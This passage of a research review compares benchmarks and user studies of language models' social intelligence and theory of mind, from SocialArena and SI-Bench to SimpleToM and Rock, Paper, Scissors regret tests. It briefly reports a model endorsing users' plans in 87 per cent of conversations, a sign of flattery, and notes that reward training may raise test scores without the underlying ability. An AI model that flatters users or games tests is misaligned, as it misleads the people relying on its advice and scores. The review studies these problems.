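At least three raters judged each pair of anonymous replies, and the majority decided. Wang and colleagues collected 17,676 votes at a cost of $132,400. They checked a sample of each rater's work and removed the rater's votes from any batch in which fewer than 75 per cent of the checked items passed. Raters showed little preference for longer replies, which won 51 per cent of the comparisons.

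### Who leads, and in which scenes

SocialArena ranks its models by Elo, a rating system from chess in which a model gains points for a win and loses them for a defeat, and the change is larger when the result is unexpected. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by d points is expected to win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, or about 64 per cent for a lead of 100 points.

Of the 15 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8, with similar ratings. These versions date from November 2025 to January 2026, so the ranking doesn't show which leading model is best in late 2026. Three fairly small models, Qwen3-32B, gpt-oss-20b and Olmo 3.1 32B Think, came near the bottom.

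The order of the top three is uncertain. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, so 17,676 votes, at three per comparison, allow about 56 comparisons for each pair. One of two equally good models could easily win 60 per cent of those by luck. Each model's overall rating is more reliable because it draws on nearly 800 comparisons.

A Qwen model wrote the scenes, which may favor other Qwen models. The evidence for this is mixed, since Qwen3-Max came second but Qwen3-32B ranked low and Qwen3.5-397B performed poorly.

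Wang and colleagues argue that social intelligence is largely separate from problem-solving. They point out that Qwen3.5-397B did much worse than Qwen3-Max, and GLM-5 much worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the models in each pair have similar results in science, coding or agent tasks. Two pairs can show that models with similar problem-solving ability sometimes differ in social intelligence. But the smallest models also came last, as one would expect if general ability still mattered a great deal.

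Elo gives each model a single score, which works badly if the best model depends on the situation. To check whether it does, Wang and colleagues ranked the models separately for different kinds of scene. They also split the comparisons for each kind into two random halves to see whether the ranking would repeat. The two halves gave similar rankings for conflicts and for scenes between friends, family, strangers, couples, and bosses and their staff. The rankings for these different kinds of scene had little in common, so the differences are unlikely to be noise. Scenes at work, in business and between neighbours produced rankings close to the one for conflict, probably because so many of them contain a conflict.

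A developer choosing a model for office mediation should therefore look at the conflict ranking before the overall one. The overall ranking also depends on the mix of scenes. The grid gives all its combinations equal weight, but in real life some come up more often than others.

Elo also can't show whether the top-ranked model is good, because it only compares the models with one another and the ranking includes no human-written replies.

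### Do models understand more than they act on?

Raters had to explain their votes. A language model turned their comments into 51,203 separate judgements, and Wang and colleagues grouped these into 100 criteria. Six of the ten most common criteria concern behaviour, such as whether a reply calms a conflict, repairs a relationship or solves a problem. Comments on behaviour were mostly negative. Wang and colleagues conclude that models perceive social cues but fail to act on them suitably.

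SI-Bench's scores support the same conclusion, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper classifies 60 of the 100 criteria as being about behaviour, so having six of them in the top ten is what one would expect if behaviour came up no more often than anything else. The instructions also directed raters' attention towards behaviour, by telling them to count a correct analysis of someone's feelings as better only if it led to a better reply, and otherwise to call it a tie.

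The comments on understanding were also overwhelmingly negative. Only staying in character got a fairly even mix of praise and criticism. The raters therefore found fault with both what models inferred and what they did about it. Their complaints don't establish that models are better at understanding than at responding.

### Real texts or many raters

SI-Bench has the more realistic texts. Real people wrote the difficult messages for their own reasons, in language a scene generator would be unlikely to produce. But the texts all come from one app, and the scores depend on three raters, one expert, and one idea of a good reply. SocialArena covers many more relationships, and its raters are roughly half native English speakers and half native Chinese speakers. But its situations are invented. Jamie has no feelings about Alex's success beyond those the scene gives him, so a rater can't misjudge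 him the way they could misjudge a real friend.

The raters for both benchmarks are onlookers, who may like a reply that the recipient would have hated. Adding more raters would not make up for the lack of the recipient's own judgment.

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) uses judgments from the people who took part in the conversations. Eleven American adults had 200 conversations with undisclosed models on topics such as money, friends and romantic relationships. After each conversation, they went through it turn by turn, recorded how they had felt, and compared three versions of every reply, including one they had written. Eleven other models then read the conversations one turn at a time and predicted which version the participant had preferred. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, getting 64.6 per cent of pairs right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Five of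 the models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tended to rank the three versions in the wrong order.

People also found this difficult. Three outsiders tried to predict the participants' choices in seven of the conversations and were right in 50 to 72 per cent of pairs, so at least one of them did no better than chance. Seven conversations is a very small sample, but the result is a reason to doubt that SI-Bench's students or SocialArena's raters could tell what the recipient of a message would have wanted.

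AttuneBench's results also depended on the type of question. Opus 4.7 came last at predicting the answers to yes-or-no questions about how participants wanted a model to behave at a given point in the conversation. It got 76.7 per cent right, while Mistral Large came first with 82.7 per cent. The original conversations were live, but the models under test only read the transcripts, and participants never saw the models' replies.

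### Studies in which a person answers back

In a few studies from 2026, people did respond to the model under test. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, had 100 people discuss a problem that mattered to them, such as a job crisis or pressure at university. In each of three rounds, participants ranked anonymous replies from versions of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, some of which had special training or instructions in theory of mind. The improvements were mostly too small for participants to notice. The conversation always continued from the reply the participant ranked first, which kept it pleasant but meant that no model had to continue from its own bad replies.

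Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured what people did after a conversation as well as what they thought of it. Participants had a chance of winning £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Those who talked to ChatGPT rated their adviser much more trustworthy and convincing than those who talked to a person did. They planned to give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice. The differences in donations were not statistically significant, although the study can't rule out an effect of a few pounds.

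ChatGPT therefore had a large lead in ratings but no detectable lead in influence. Its higher ratings may partly reflect how often it agreed with people. It endorsed what the person planned to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. In both groups, people who found their adviser more agreeable also found them less manipulative. If SocialArena's raters have the same tendency, they could favour flattering replies, though SocialArena's rules against sympathising with wrongdoers would limit this.

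The same experiment showed that a model's answers when tested alone can differ greatly from its advice in conversation. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision directly to ChatGPT, it gave the entire £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In live conversations, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. A single reply to a fixed text, as in SI-Bench and SocialArena, may be a similarly poor guide to a model's tenth reply in a conversation it has helped to shape.

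Some failures appear only when both sides of a conversation can adapt. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs described the same ten abstract shapes to each other over 50 turns. Two people usually settle on short nicknames for the shapes, and two models also developed shared ways of describing them. In mixed pairs, the person often proposed a nickname that the model didn't adopt. A rater who saw only one of the model's descriptions might not have noticed the problem.

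Tests with live people are still rare. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, examined 113 works on systems that model other people or agents, including 25 papers on language models. Only three of those 25 had people take part in the interaction or role-play, and none tested whether a model could predict a live person's response to a move that the researchers or the system had chosen. The audit excluded pure benchmarks such as SOTOPIA, so it doesn't show how rare such tests are in the whole field.

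Jiang and Wang propose an experiment that would fill this gap. At a fixed point in a negotiation, the system has two prepared messages, one that makes a concession and one that repeats the offer with a reason. A model predicts how likely the person is to accept after each message. The researchers then send one of the messages at random and compare the prediction with what the person does. The random choice matters because negotiators often concede when a deal is already close, so a model given only transcripts could overestimate how much concessions help.

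With consent from both users, the same design could test replies to the messages in SI-Bench. It would show whether a model that explains a sarcastic remark well can also predict which of two replies will get a friendly response. But good predictions would not guarantee good choices. Jiang and Wang cite an older study of an educational game in which a model's predictions of learners' responses improved while the teaching strategy chosen with its help got worse results.

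## Whether a good test score predicts good social behaviour

To tell Marta about her deadline, Leo has to work out that she thinks the report is due on Friday, predict that she will therefore leave much of it until Thursday, and decide what to say. ToMi, Hi-ToM and FANToM test the first of these steps. Several studies since 2024 have examined whether models that can do the first step can also do the other two, though the studies don't all divide the steps in the same way.

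### Predicting a move and losing to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most theory-of-mind tests for language models are "broken" because they measure only prediction. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict other people's actions, beliefs or feelings, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt sensibly to how a particular partner behaves. Testers can usually assume that a person who predicts correctly will also use the prediction, but Riemer and colleagues found that this assumption doesn't hold for language models.

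Their simplest example is 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner who always makes the same move. Suppose it is rock. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, so after a few rounds the model should play paper every time. The researchers measure its play by regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible score. If r*ₜ is the best possible score in round t and rₜ is the model's score, the regret per round over T rounds is

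(1/T) × Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ).

Always playing paper gives a regret of 0. Random play averages a score of 0, which is a regret of 1.

The researchers also had each model predict the partner's next move, and calculated how well it would have done if it had played the best reply to each prediction. Suppose the partner plays rock. A model that wrongly expected paper would play scissors and lose, for a regret of 2. A model that wrongly expected scissors would play rock and draw, for a regret of 1. A wrong prediction therefore adds 1.5 to regret on average, and a model with prediction accuracy a would have a regret of 1.5 × (1 − a). The first row of the table is for a simple program that learns from counts of past moves and results.

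| Player | Predictions correct | Regret if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Llama-2 70B predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly but played about as badly as a random player. In early experiments, models spread their choices roughly evenly over the three moves. In game theory, this is the recommended strategy against an unknown opponent because nobody can exploit it, but it gains no advantage over an opponent who never changes.

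### Poor planning as an explanation

These failures may have little to do with understanding others. To play well, a model also has to read a table of payoffs, follow a long record of earlier rounds and work out which move wins. Riemer and colleagues tested this by telling Llama 3 70B its partner's next move, so it had nothing to predict. Its regret was still 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt stressed getting the highest score. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, the figures were 0.839 and 0.767, compared with 0.086 for the counting program.

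The researchers present this as further evidence of a gap in functional theory of mind, but it supports the planning explanation at least as well, because a player who has been told the partner's move doesn't need theory of mind to beat it. Without the record of earlier rounds, the model's regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors rose to 1.275, worse than random play, even though the prompt still gave the partner's move and the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, leaving out either the record or the payoffs cut its regret from 0.767 to less than 0.25. A model that plays better with less information is probably having trouble with the prompt, and Riemer and colleagues also point to the difficulty of reasoning over long texts.

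The high prediction scores are also open to doubt. Mixtral was right 96.7 per cent of the time when it only had to continue the record of play, 59.6 per cent when it was asked the same thing as a question, and 33.5 per cent, which is chance level, when it reasoned step by step first. Language models learn from any text to continue "rock, rock, rock" with another "rock", and doing so doesn't require an idea of the partner. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between continuing a pattern and making a decision.

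The DeepSeek model, which reasons at length before answering, shows the opposite pattern. It played slightly better than the counting program but predicted the partner's move correctly only 64 per cent of the time. A player that nearly always answers rock with paper is clearly responding to the rock, even if it gives a different prediction when asked. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, against a partner that reacted to its moves, the same model predicted 88.9 per cent of the partner's moves correctly and still had a regret of 4.789, compared with 0.248 for the counting program.

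None of these models is recent, and Riemer and colleagues accept that training on the games would easily fix the failures. They also accept that prediction is enough for some purposes. A person who asks a model what a colleague's curt e-mail probably means can decide how to reply themselves. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models acting on their own cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that neither larger models nor standard reasoning methods reliably help.

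### Mary and the mouldy chips

The step from a belief to the behaviour it causes is the subject of a benchmark by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*. In one of its stories, Mary takes a can of Pringles off a supermarket shelf and heads for the till, but the chips inside are mouldy. The model answers three questions, each with two options:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
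2. Will she pay for the chips or report the mould?
3. She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

Gu and colleagues say the first question tests explicit theory of mind and the other two test applied theory of mind. Language models wrote the stories, and the researchers kept only those that all three annotators found sound, which left 1,147. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model being tested has to work out what people can know. For example, it has to recognise that nobody can see inside a sealed can.

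These are some of the results, in per cent. Guessing would score 50 on each question.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

GPT-5 almost always correctly answered that the character didn't know about the problem, but in over a third of the stories it predicted that she would act as if she did. In another story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and alert animal control. When the researchers told it to think step by step, it discussed the danger of a bite at length and gave the same answer, without mentioning that the neighbour couldn't see the snake.

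Including a model's own answer to the awareness question in the prompt worked much better than general advice to think. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent on behaviour and from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent on judgement. GPT-4o improved to 82.8 per cent on behaviour but only to 42.2 per cent on judgement. The reminder adds no new fact about Mary, but it suggests that her ignorance matters. Wagner and colleagues say ordinary belief questions give the same hint.

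The wide gap on judgement may partly come from the design of the test. In every story the main character is unaware of the problem, so the right answer to the first question is always no and the right answer to the third is always that the action was reasonable. A model that always answered negatively would get every first question right and every third question wrong without considering Mary. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8 per cent on awareness, while the larger 3B version scored 62.1, so a bias towards negative answers probably affects the scores. Such a bias explains the behaviour results less easily, because that question offers two actions instead of a yes or no.

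All three questions are still about someone else, so even a correct prediction that Mary will pay shows only what Riemer and colleagues call literal theory of mind. A test of functional theory of mind would have the model play someone next to her in the queue and record whether it mentioned the mould.

### Closing the gap with reminders and examples

A low score on the applied questions could mean that a model can't work out what behaviour a belief will cause, or that it can but usually doesn't. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* tried to separate these explanations by giving three fairly small models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-oss-20B, different kinds of help. One was the reminder, and another was a worked example (a similar question with its answer). A third used the same example to adjust a small part of the model just before each question, and then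 undid the change.

Without help, Llama answered 99.4 per cent of SimpleToM's awareness questions correctly, but only 28.9 per cent of the behaviour questions and 26.2 per cent of the judgement questions. The reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2 per cent, and adding the adjustment raised it to 69.7 per cent, closing nearly three fifths of the gap between awareness and behaviour. On the behaviour and judgement questions combined, the reminder and adjustment together raised the score from 27.5 per cent to 51.7 per cent, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. This closed about a third of the gap between the combined score and awareness.

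The worked example raised Llama's behaviour score to 66.0 per cent but lowered its judgement score to 14.0 per cent, so the model had not learned to take the character's view in general. Across the three models, the adjustment added only 1.3 to 5.5 points to the gain from the reminder alone.

These results show that ordinary testing understates what the models can do with help, but not that the models would do it unprompted, which dealing with people requires. Knowing someone's state of mind is also not always enough. On DynToM, a test in which people's mental states change over time, overall accuracy was only 42.2 per cent for Qwen, 22.0 for Llama and 14.5 for GPT-oss, even when the researchers gave the models a table of the correct states.

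The gap also varies between tests and between studies. On DynToM, Qwen scored 7.3 points higher on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. On SimpleToM, Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 72 points in this study, but Gu and colleagues' published scores for the same model (88.1, 38.5 and 54.6 per cent) give a gap of less than 42. The newer study takes the model's most probable option as its answer, which may explain some of the difference. A model with a knowing-acting gap of 70 points in one paper therefore isn't necessarily worse than a model with a gap of 40 in another.

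### Raising the score and then talking to users

If test scores measured something that helps in conversation, methods that raise them should also improve conversations. Gong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, using four published methods:

- Foresee and reflect: a prompt tells the model to work out what the user is trying to achieve and what they might ask next.
- Perspective-taking: a prompt tells the model to consider what the user knows, wants and may have misunderstood.
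- Imitation training: the model learns to reproduce correct answers to ExploreToM's stories, rewritten so that the main character is "I".
- Reward training: the model earns rewards for correct answers to such stories, following the procedure of Lu and colleagues.

The researchers couldn't apply reward training to GPT-4o, which left seven modified models to compare with the two originals. In the ChatBench test shown in the table, a user and the model work together on exam questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics. The support scores are averages over seven qualities, such as empathy and safety, on two sets of conversations about emotional problems. The last column shows the average rank that human participants gave each model, where lower is better. If participants liked all versions equally, the average rank would be 2.5 for the GPT-4o versions and 3 for the Llama versions.

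| Model and method | Hi-ToM, first person | ChatBench | Support, two sets | Users' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 83.2% | 7.37, 7.36 | 2.53 |
| – foresee and reflect | 50.7% | 83.4% | 7.58, 7.54 | 2.48 |
| – perspective-taking | 51.3% | 82.6% | 7.58, 7.42 | 2.43 |
| – imitation training | 52.0% | 83.3% | 7.40, 7.47 | 2.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | 71.4% | 7.37, 7.45 | 3.09 |
| – foresee and reflect | 38.8% | 71.0% | 7.39, 7.50 | 2.97 |
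| – perspective-taking | 37.5% | 69.9% | 7.49, 7.53 | 2.88 |
| – imitation training | 38.1% | 69.6% | 7.36, 7.39 | 2.98 |
| – reward training | – | 70.8% | 7.38, 7.39 | 3.08 |

No method produced a statistically significant gain in joint problem-solving on exam questions, coding or document editing. Imitation training lowered Llama's physics score by a statistically significant 6.6 points. GPT-4o scored up to 4.3 points higher on moral questions, where one might expect theory of mind to help, but this could be chance.

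In emotional support, the two prompts led to small but significant gains for GPT-4o. When a user mentioned taking photos at an art gallery, the original model offered to answer any questions, while the modified versions tried to guess what the user might want to know. Perspective-taking also improved Llama's results, but after reward training its ethics ratings fell by 0.35 on one set of conversations and 0.40 on the other, and its safety rating fell on the second set.

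The 100 participants hardly noticed any of this. Their rankings were about as mixed as if all the versions had been equally good (p = 0.52 for the GPT-4o group and 0.94 for the Llama group). The published statistics imply about 50 people in each group, so the study could have detected a strong preference but probably not a slight one, such as 55 per cent of users preferring a modified version to the original.

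The study is weaker evidence against static tests than its overall result suggests. Most of the methods barely raised the static scores, so they could hardly have changed the conversations much. GPT-4o gained at most three points on Hi-ToM, and perspective-taking lowered its ToMi score from 74.3 to 73.4 per cent.

Reward training is the exception. It raised Llama's score on ToMi, a static test, from 60.5 to 80.6 per cent, but the trained model did no better at joint problem-solving, and participants ranked it first only 11.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. However, Lu and colleagues had found that small models can learn the patterns in such stories while their written reasoning shrinks to almost nothing, so the training may have raised the score without improving the ability behind it. If so, we can infer little from the lack of benefit about what scores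 mean for models that never trained on the test.

Both base models date from 2024. Newer models that reason before answering may already do some of what the two prompts are meant to elicit, so the prompts could help them even less. These models might also be better at using what they infer.

The findings are also limited because only the emotional conversations involved human participants, while the problem-solving tasks used simulated users. In the customer service studies, simulated customers tended to say what they wanted clearly and early, whereas real ones left things out. A model that is good at inferring unstated needs has little chance to show it when users state them, and even less when the task is a physics exam question, where the main difficulty is the physics.

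### Do the same models come out ahead?

Comparing ordinary models avoids the problem of training for the test, but few studies give the same models both a social quiz and a conversation. In SI-Bench, scores for reading a message and for replying to it are only moderately related. In SocialEval, the same model led on both scores in Chinese, but different models led in English.

In SOTOPIA, Llama-2-70b-chat scored below GPT-3.5 on nearly every dimension, including believability (8.10 against 9.15) and relationship (0.91 against 1.23), despite matching it on general language tests. Llama-2-70b-chat often lost track of its character or failed to move the conversation forward. Zhou and colleagues suspect that it had less training on human feedback and conversations with users. If so, it was less trained for conversation, which a test of general language understanding would not reveal.

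In that study, GPT-4 performed best on most dimensions, and the much weaker MPT-30b-chat came last on most. General ability therefore predicted the top and bottom of the ranking but did not distinguish between two models in the middle. This suggests that scores on general language tests are reasonable for ruling out weak models but poor for choosing between similar ones.

On *NICE*, five newer models beat people overall but not in communication. Qi and colleagues found that the two best models overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored lowest on communication, at 38.9 and 36.1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 came last overall but first on communication, at 50.0 per cent. They infer that communication is a fairly independent skill.

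The reversal depends on very few items. Each model answered the 12 communication items three times, and GPT-5.5 was right in 13 of 36 attempts and Claude in 18, a difference of less than two items. On the few items about multi-turn conversation, Claude was always right and Qwen3.6-Plus always wrong.

GPT-5.5 and Claude make a recognisable mistake on one NICE item, about a first meeting. One of the responses is to bow at 180 degrees, which 71 per cent of people ranked as the worst option. Neither model ever ranked it worst, and GPT-5.5 explained that the bow expressed politeness. But NICE is itself a static test, and communication was also the human group's lowest score. Although its results show that an average can hide a weak area, they can't show how any of the five models would behave at a first meeting.

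*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested action more directly by placing two agents in a virtual room with two boxes. One agent knows which box holds a reward and has to guide or mislead the other through speech, movement, gaze and facial expression. The study tested 11 small open models that process both images and text, each with at most 14 billion parameters. Most could not produce consistent signals, and the agents in the second role failed to use signals even when they were present. Several models could barely move. As in Rock, Paper, Scissors, the task requires much more than understanding the other player, so failure has several possible causes.

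### A necessary part or a different ability

These findings allow two interpretations of static tests. One is that the tests measure a necessary part of social skill. Leo can only correct Marta's mistake by luck if he doesn't realise she has made one. A low score would then suggest that a model will behave poorly in conversation, but a model with a high score might still not use what it knows. The other interpretation is that answering questions about a story and dealing with a partner are different abilities, and a model could be good at either without the other.

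To tell them apart, a researcher would need the same situations in both forms. Suppose a model faces 200 situations like Marta's. In one session it answers a question about what the person believes, and in a separate session it talks to that person. The sessions have to be separate because, as the reminders showed, asking the question can change what the model does next. These invented results show what each reading predicts:

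| | Acts well after a right answer (160 situations) | Acts well after a wrong answer (40 situations) |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary part | 96 (60%) | 4 (10%) |
| Different ability | 80 (50%) | 20 (50%) |

In both cases the model answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly and acts well in 100 of the 200 conversations, so a researcher can't tell from the two overall scores which reading is right. The researcher can tell from the second column, because success after a wrong answer should be rare if the first reading is right, and about as common as success after a right answer if the second is. Some situations are harder than others in every way, which would produce a link even between unrelated abilities, so the researcher would also need to compare situations of similar difficulty.

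A second experiment would correct the model's wrong answers before the conversation, for example by telling it that Marta still thinks the report is due on Friday. The first reading predicts a clear improvement in those conversations, and the second predicts little change. Riemer and colleagues did something similar by revealing the partner's next move. Llama 3 70B's regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors fell from 0.444, with a plain prompt to choose a move, to 0.238, so the information helped but didn't make it a good player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its regret fell only from 0.996 to 0.839.

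For simple beliefs, the first reading currently has more support. Supplying the right belief, or just pointing to it, improved what models did next in both the supermarket stories and Rock, Paper, Scissors. The main evidence against it is the DeepSeek model that played well while predicting poorly. But that model faced a fixed opponent, which is unusually easy to adapt to without thinking about its mind, and the counting program adapted to it too.

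There is much less reason to think a model must be able to answer Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions to treat people well. No study here shows that it must, and people seldom follow such long chains of beliefs about beliefs themselves. Researchers could test this by comparing models that score the same on first- and second-order questions but differently on fourth-order ones. If the models did equally well with real people, the higher-order scores would be measuring something other than what good social behaviour requires.
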